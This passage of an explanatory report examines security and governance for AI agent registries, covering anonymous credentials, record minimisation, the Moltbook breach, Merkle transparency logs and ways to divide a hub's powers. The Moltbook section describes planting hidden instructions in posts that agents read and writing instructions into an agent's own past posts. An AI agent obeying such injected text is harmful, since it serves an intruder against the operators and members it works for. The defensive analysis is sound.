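Anyone with seed₃ can compute seed₄ but not seed₂. The hub can therefore block Harlow's agent for the rest of the day without learning what it did earlier. The ban ends when the next day's tickets begin, so a report from the factory's accountant the next morning would come too late. If the two managers share their records, they can identify every agent.

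**BLAC**, short for Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials, needs no managers that could expose an agent. In each session, the agent leaves a ticket computed from its secret key and a fresh random number. If somebody complains about a session, the hub adds its ticket to a public blocklist. Every agent that connects then has to prove in zero knowledge that none of the tickets on the list came from its key. Harlow's agent can't do this, so the hub turns it away without learning who it is.

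The proof gets longer with each ticket on the list. If each entry added a millisecond (an assumed figure), a list of 10,000 would add ten seconds to every connection. Harlow also couldn't receive a proper notice of its suspension, because the hub wouldn't know where to send it. The agent would have to find the ticket on the list and start the appeal itself.

Both systems only work if operators can't easily get another credential. They also leave the hub without a history of the agent's behaviour, so it has to rely on complaints to know whom to block.

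### Proposals for agents

The newest proposals combine anonymous endorsements with hidden balances. Mozilla calls its version Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, set out the same approach as a draft internet standard. Applied to a hub, it would take three steps:

1. An organisation that already knows the factory, such as its bank, gives the purchasing agent an endorsement.
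2. The agent proves to the hub that it has an endorsement from one of the organisations the hub trusts, without showing which. The hub issues a credential and makes sure that nobody can use that endorsement there again.
3. At each contact, the agent presents the credential. The hub learns only whether the hidden balance meets its condition, and then updates the balance.

An agent can carry its user's credential, so the user loses access if the agent misbehaves, even though the hub never learns the user's name. An operator can also endorse its own agents, and each hub can decide whether to accept the endorsement.

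A drawback of hiding the endorser is that the hub has to give every agent the same starting balance, whether its endorser is a bank that endorses only established companies or a free email service that endorses anyone. Mozilla says that in practice this balance will have to suit the weakest endorser. Agents can earn more through good behaviour.

Rescorla and Barnes normally let a website see which organisation vouched for a client, so the site can set a different limit for each organisation. They say anonymity rules out lists of allowed or banned clients, audits of a client's behaviour, and a reputation for each client. Two clients can also pool their allowances if they visit different sites. An earlier version of the draft, from April, used a credential that penalises overuse automatically. Rescorla and Barnes explain there that a client's requests are unlinkable up to its limit, but any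 beyond the limit can be linked.

These designs are at an early stage. Rescorla and Barnes warn that theirs has had no significant security analysis. They also point out that the one-time value in the companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), doesn't seem to include the site's name, an omission that might prevent a client from using one endorsement at several sites. The IETF has opened a mailing list for MoLE but labels it a "non-working group" list.

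The proposals protect visitors to websites, and a hub could similarly protect buyers. Northfield, as a seller, wants customers to find it, so it can trade under its own name with a public record. The factory, as a buyer, could ask for quotes anonymously and identify itself only when it pays a deposit. The hub would still apply its baselines, reputation scores and blocks to sellers, and would use hidden balances to stop buyers from flooding sellers with requests.

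The factory would also need a way to receive answers. Dangol notes that A2A's push notifications are designed for agents with a fixed address, but an agent can instead fetch its updates. The purchasing agent could open a temporary mailbox for each request and collect the quotes from there. The agent would still have to hide its network address, which the hub could use to recognise it.

### Keeping fewer records

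Even without new cryptography, a hub can reduce what it stores. This doesn't stop a dishonest owner from watching live traffic, but it limits what a thief or a curious employee can find later.

The hub can keep message records for only a short time and still use many of its tools. For example, it can update the running average of Northfield's message rate using only the previous average and the latest hourly count, so it can keep one number and delete about 960 records a day. Message franking doesn't need stored records either.

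Checking for new contacts is harder, because the hub has to remember whom Northfield has written to. It could keep a list of partners without times or message sizes and drop anyone Northfield hasn't contacted for 30 days. Storing hashes instead of names would add little protection, because someone who stole the list could hash the names of all 100,000 agents and look for matches. Deletion also helps patient attackers, so the hub should keep weekly totals for each agent to detect slow changes.

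If the hub records only the date of each message, its log no longer shows that the credit check and the contract review followed the talks with Northfield. Limits such as eight messages in ten seconds still work if the software applies them before rounding the time. But rounding times isn't enough on its own, because the classifier's accuracy fell by at most six percentage points when Dangol removed any one type of information, such as timing, from the live test. The hub therefore also has to round message sizes and, where it can, separate the names from the other data.

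**Aggregate statistics.** To find out which endorsers let in the most abusers, Mozilla suggests using systems like Prio, which add up private reports without revealing any of them. Suppose the factory wants to report one bad experience. Its software splits the number 1 into two random-looking parts, such as 734 and −733, and sends each to a different server. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all members and publishes only its total. The sum of the two totals is the number of bad experiences reported.

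A hub can use these totals to notice that fraud is rising or that one endorser is careless, but not to find the agent responsible. Buyers' answers stay private only if the two servers don't share their records and enough buyers report, because a total from a single buyer reveals that buyer's answer.

If different companies run the registry and the relay, neither sees both the factory's search and the messages that follow. This makes the whole purchase harder to reconstruct, although the relay's owner can look up Northfield in the registry and see that it sells filters.

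A stronger version is Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard that splits delivery between two companies. One sees who is sending but not the request, and the other sees the request but not who sent it. In Dangol's live test, an observer could then learn no more from searches than by guessing. The observer still identified 65% of workflows from the size, timing and order of the messages, so the agents would need padding as well.

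## What if the hub itself fails or abuses its position?

The mechanisms that protect members from one another also give the hub power over all of them. The hub keeps the list of agents' keys, computes Northfield's reputation score and can cut off Harlow. Its owner could misuse this power or carelessly let a thief get hold of it. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is a well-documented example of such carelessness.

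### How Moltbook failed

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write all the code. Agents could post, comment, vote and send private messages, while people could in theory only watch.

Each new agent received an API key, a secret code that software sends with its requests to identify its account. Moltbook then asked the agent's owner to confirm the link by posting on X. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly says that just over 16,000 of the 1.5 million agents were verified, or about 1%.

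O'Reilly and the security company Wiz separately discovered that Moltbook's database was open to everyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service, and that the website's public code contained a Supabase key. Publishing this key is normal, because Supabase relies on separate access rules to limit what someone with the key can do. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who copied the key could read and change the whole database.

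The repair took just under three hours (times in UTC):

- **31 January, 22:06:** Wiz reports the open database.
- **23:29:** Moltbook closes the tables with agents' keys and owners' details.
- **1 February, 00:13:** It closes the private messages and votes.
- **00:31:** Wiz finds that strangers can still edit any post.
- **00:44:** Moltbook blocks the editing.
- **01:00:** It closes the last exposed tables.

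Wiz could read about 1.5 million API keys and 4,060 private conversations leaked from Moltbook. Some of the conversations contained keys for OpenAI accounts, so the leak put those accounts at risk too.

News reports give different numbers of email addresses. Wiz gives a total of 35,000, including 29,631 from a sign-up list for a planned developer product. Most therefore didn't come from agent owners' records, although the Institute for Security and Technology describes them all as owners' addresses. The Reuters story *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole* mentions more than 6,000 owners. Adding these to the sign-up list gives about 35,600, so the Reuters and Wiz figures are probably consistent. The "over 25,000 accounts" in OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026) comes from an AI-generated summary and doesn't match any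 count in Wiz's report.

The number of fake agents is less certain. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, Nolan (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he could register a million agents in minutes, but this doesn't mean that he did. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database* reports more than 400,000 accounts for his test. Either way, Moltbook did not limit registrations, so its count of 1.5 million agents is weak evidence of how many were active or independent.

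The well-known average of 88 agents per person is also doubtful. Wiz got it by dividing all 1.5 million agents by the 17,000 owners in the database. If only about 16,000 agents had a verified owner, most of the others may have had no recorded owner.

People could also pose as agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) notes that anyone with an API key could post on behalf of a registered agent. In one viral post, an agent seemed to call on others to develop a secret language. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that a person had used the open database to write the post under an agent's name.

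The Next Web and TechRadar report that Moltbook went offline briefly and reset every API key. O'Reilly had earlier assumed that Moltbook wouldn't reset the keys, because doing so would lock out every agent and it might have no other way to send out new ones. A hub should therefore record a second way to reach each operator before anything goes wrong.

### What Meta bought

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook. Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) reports that Meta hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr and did not disclose the price. A Meta spokesperson praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. In an internal post, Meta vice-president Vishal Shah described "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

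Shah's description fits the plan better than the site in February, when about 99% of the agents were unverified. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that the verified share had risen to 7.3% by 1 October, when 214,000 of the 2.92 million agents listed on Moltbook had an owner confirmed by email and a post on X. Moltbook can also make an agent solve a "reverse captcha", a puzzle meant to prove that it is software. But a person can have a program solve the puzzle and still decide what the account posts.

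### Two failures with different remedies

Moltbook had two security problems, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. It failed to check who its members were, so one person could register a huge number of agents. It also left the database of its members' data open, so a stranger could post as any agent.

Better identity checks can make a data breach worse, because a stolen key for "Northfield Filters, verified supplier" is more useful to a fraudster than a key for an account nobody trusts.

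A hub can reduce the damage by using challenge and response instead of API keys, because a thief who copies its list of public keys can't log in with them. This doesn't help if the thief can also change the database, because he can replace Northfield's public key with his own.

Wiz considers the ability to change data a much greater risk than the leak alone. An intruder at Moltbook could have put hidden instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read. O'Reilly described a subtler attack, where an intruder writes instructions into an agent's own past posts. The agent may later mistake these for its own words and follow them.

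After such a break-in, the hub's operators also have to work out which records are still correct. Wiz says the open database raised doubts about every post, vote and reputation score from that period.

### Other ways a hub can harm its members

| Problem | What could happen | How members might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A thief reads the factory's messages or replaces Northfield's key | Strange messages, or a warning from the hub |
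| Outage | The factory can't get quotes or check whether a supplier is still in good standing | At once |
| Biased ranking | The hub lists Eastgate first because Eastgate pays for it | Comparing search results across accounts and hubs |
| Secret blocking | The hub stops showing Northfield's offers to buyers | Searching from a second account |
| Different records for different members | The hub gives the factory a false key for Northfield and gives everyone else the real one | Comparing records |
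| Selling information | The hub tells Eastgate that the factory is negotiating with Northfield | Probably never |

Breaches and outages can happen to an honest owner, but the other four are mostly abuses and are harder to prove. For example, *AgentHub* (2025) lists searching for and ranking candidates among a registry's basic operations. Some supplier always comes first in a ranking, so an owner who favors Eastgate can claim it was the best match.

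Unequal enforcement is similarly hard to prove. Exame found three accounts on Moltbook that posted about every three minutes, although the public limit was one post every 30 minutes. It couldn't tell whether Moltbook had exempted them or had stopped enforcing the limit. In Exame's sample for June to September, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts.

### A transparency log with four entries

A transparency log makes it hard for a hub or an intruder to rewrite records secretly. *Right to History* (2026) describes a widely used example, Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs and now protects billions of them.

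The log is a list to which the hub can only add entries. The hub combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. HOL's *HCS-27*, a draft from the open-source standards group Hashgraph Online, uses these formulas:

entry hash = SHA-256(0 ‖ entry)

pair hash = SHA-256(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

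SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The 0 and 1 at the start keep anyone from passing off the hash of a pair as the hash of an entry.

A toy version can replace SHA-256 with simple arithmetic. To combine two hashes, double the left one, triple the right one, add the results and keep the last two digits. Suppose the log contains these entries:

| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northfield registers its key | 14 |
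| 2 | Eastgate registers its key | 52 |
| 3 | Harlow registers its key | 8 |
| 4 | Northfield replaces its key | 31 |

The hub computes the root in three steps:

- Entries 1 and 2: 2 × 14 + 3 × 52 = 184, which leaves 84.
- Entries 3 and 4: 2 × 8 + 3 × 31 = 109, which leaves 9.
- Root: 2 × 84 + 3 × 9 = 195, which leaves 95.

The hub then signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes both.

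The factory wants to check that Harlow's registration is in the log. The hub sends it the entry and a proof of inclusion, which consists of two hashes, 31 and 84. The factory computes the entry's hash, 8, and combines it with 31 to get 9. It then combines 84 with 9 to get 95, which matches the signed root. The factory doesn't need to see the other three entries.

If an intruder changes Harlow's key in the database, the hash of entry 3 might become 20. The second pair would then give 33 and the root would be 67, which doesn't match the root the hub signed.

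A **proof of consistency** shows that the hub has added entries without changing the old ones. Suppose the factory saved the root, 84, yesterday, when the log contained only the first two entries. The hub now sends the hash of the new pair, 9, and the factory checks that 84 and 9 combine to 95.

Unlike SHA-256, the toy arithmetic isn't secure, because many different entries would give the same result. The proofs stay short as the log grows, since doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash to a proof of inclusion. *Right to History* cites an earlier design in which a proof for a log of 80 million events is about 3 kilobytes.

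### What the log can't detect

A log protects entries after the hub writes them, but it doesn't ensure that they are true. If the hub registers a fraudster's key under Northfield's name, the log will contain a valid proof of that registration. Northfield can notice the false entry if it watches the log for its own name, but by then the factory may have paid the fraudster.

The log also doesn't show events that the hub leaves out. If the hub blocks Northfield without logging it, every proof still verifies. The hub could promise to log each suspension, so that a block without an entry would break its own rules. To avoid shaming suppliers that may be innocent, it could log only a hash of the suspension notice and a random number, as in message franking.

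Reid and colleagues recommend that participants in a shared environment keep a tamper-evident log and sign records of their own agents' actions, although a signature doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

A dishonest hub could also keep two logs, showing the factory the one with root 95 and Northfield another with root 67. Each log would pass all its tests. But if the factory and Northfield compare roots, they will have two signed statements that give different roots for a log of four entries. The statements can't both be right, and anyone can check the signatures.

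### Publishing the roots: ANS and HCS-27

Members can't be expected to compare roots with one another, so someone else has to do it for them. *Checkpointed Local Log* (Mih, 2026) gives this job to a "witness", an outside party that collects a log's signed roots and checks that each is consistent with the earlier ones.

Snitker's *HCS-27 Standard*, a draft for the log of the Agent Name Service (ANS), proposes that the log's operator regularly publish a checkpoint on Hedera, a public ledger that records messages in a single order. Each checkpoint contains the number of entries in the log, its root, and the same two values from the previous checkpoint. The factory and Northfield can then both look up the same root on Hedera.

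A checkpoint every five minutes makes 288 a day. Hedera limits messages to 1,024 bytes, so the checkpoints take up less than 0.3 megabytes a day, however many agents register. The log entries stay off the ledger, but outsiders can still see how fast the log grows.

GoDaddy and HOL announced the draft together. GoDaddy says that ANS has been in production since November 2025 and that the new standards let anyone audit the registry's history without trusting a single operator. Snitker's list of risks shows that this depends on several conditions:

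- The operator could publish two conflicting series of checkpoints, so auditors have to agree on which one to follow.
- If an agent loses its registration just after a checkpoint, the change may not show up there for another five minutes.
- The ledger contains only the roots. If the operator refuses to hand over entries and proofs, an auditor can see that the log has changed but not how.

Signing the checkpoints is optional, though auditors can still see which Hedera account paid to publish them. The draft also lacks a complete worked example that developers could use to test their software. HCS-27 is a sensible way to expose a hub that keeps two logs, but someone still has to request and check the proofs.

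### One hub, several registries or a public ledger

A log makes some abuses visible without changing who is in charge. Hubs also differ in how they divide control.

The best argument for one central hub is that somebody can act quickly and is responsible if they don't. Wiz had to contact only one person at Moltbook, and the worst holes were closed within hours. If Harlow's agent starts spreading hidden instructions, a central hub can cut it off everywhere at once. But centralization also meant that one mistake exposed 1.5 million keys and one sale gave Meta the entire registry.

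With **federated registries**, several organisations each register their own members and recognise one another's. The best argument for this design is that it limits the damage from any one failure. If ten registries had each held a tenth of Moltbook's agents, one open database would have exposed 150,000 keys instead of 1.5 million. Members who distrust their registry can also move to another without leaving the network.

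However, blocking takes longer. If each registry fetches the others' blocklists every 15 minutes and Harlow's agent writes to ten new buyers a minute, the agent could reach another 150 buyers after its own registry has blocked it. Registries may also disagree about whether to block it.

ANS has elements of both designs. GoDaddy's *Agent Name Service (ANS)* describes its services as federated, while the April draft builds the architecture around a central registration authority. Courtney and colleagues separate registration from search, so independent services can build competing indexes from the same log. The factory can compare their results, which is a good defence against biased ranking. But every identity still depends on a domain name, so whoever can suspend the domain can disrupt the agent.

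A **permissionless ledger** lets anyone register without an owner's permission. The best argument for it is that nobody can secretly delete Northfield or show the factory a different record from the one others see. Outsiders can also inspect it. Researchers could trace suspicious ratings under ERC-8004 because the data were public, whereas Wiz learned how few owners Moltbook had on record only because the database was left open by mistake.

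The weakness is that nobody can remove Harlow from the ledger either, so each buyer, or each service that buyers use, has to block Harlow separately. Whoever can afford the most accounts can also gain influence over a ledger without an owner, as the ratings under ERC-8004 suggest.

| | Central hub | Federated registries | Permissionless ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | One owner to complain to or sue | Each registry answers for its own members | Often nobody |
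| Speed of blocking | Immediate across the hub | Immediate at one registry, slower at the rest | Up to each buyer or service |
| Privacy | The owner can see all traffic | Each registry sees part of it | Registrations and ratings are public and permanent |
| Resistance to capture | Low, since one sale or court order can change control | Higher, unless one registry dominates | High against an owner, lower against fake accounts |

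For the factory's purchase, a ledger alone is the weakest choice, because the factory needs someone who can stop a fraud and answer a complaint. Federated registries are a reasonable compromise if there are enough of them to give members a real choice. The registries can still use a public ledger just to store roots, as HCS-27 proposes.

### Using more than one hub

The factory can also protect itself by joining two hubs. A hub that fails 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If two such hubs fail independently, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. The benefit is smaller if both rent servers from the same cloud company.

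A second hub also makes it easier to catch a dishonest one. If Northfield comes first on one hub and doesn't appear on the other, the factory can ask why. It can also compare the keys that the two hubs list for Northfield.

But the second hub holds another copy of the factory's profile. If each hub has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks the profile is

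1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The factory could limit this by giving the second hub only what it needs for a basic search. The factory should also keep its own private key and its own copies of contracts and receipts, so that it can move its business if one hub closes or changes hands.

### Separating the hub's powers

Even with several hubs to choose from, a supplier that depends on one of them has little protection if the same owner writes the rules, enforces them and decides appeals. One proposal is to separate these powers, much as many countries separate parliament, government and courts:

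- **Rule-making:** a council of members decides what is forbidden and publishes the rules in advance.
- **Execution:** the hub's software and staff apply the rules.
- **Adjudication:** an outside arbitrator decides whether they applied them correctly.

Harlow would then appeal to the arbitrator instead of the hub. If the arbitrator ruled in Harlow's favour, the council could change the rule to give suppliers a chance to remove a copied instruction before the hub suspends them.

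To prevent Sybil attacks, the council should give one vote to each operator, not to each agent. The hub also shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss the arbitrator on its own, since an arbitrator who wants to keep the job might avoid ruling against the hub.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) separates some of these roles. According to its website, a steering committee guides the project's technical direction and governance, while registration authorities handle registrations. But the HCS-27 draft leaves policies on names and disputes to others, so Northfield couldn't use even a perfectly kept log to find out where to appeal.

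Formal separation also doesn't stop an owner who controls the servers from ignoring a ruling. The membership contract would have to make rulings enforceable in court, and the hub could log each ruling and the date it complied. Members can put further pressure on the owner if they can take their keys and records to another hub.

The hub still has to act in an emergency before a council or arbitrator can meet. It could be allowed to suspend an agent for up to 24 hours, unless the arbitrator extends the suspension. The rules should also forbid a second suspension on the same evidence, or the owner could keep Northfield off the hub indefinitely by suspending it again every day.
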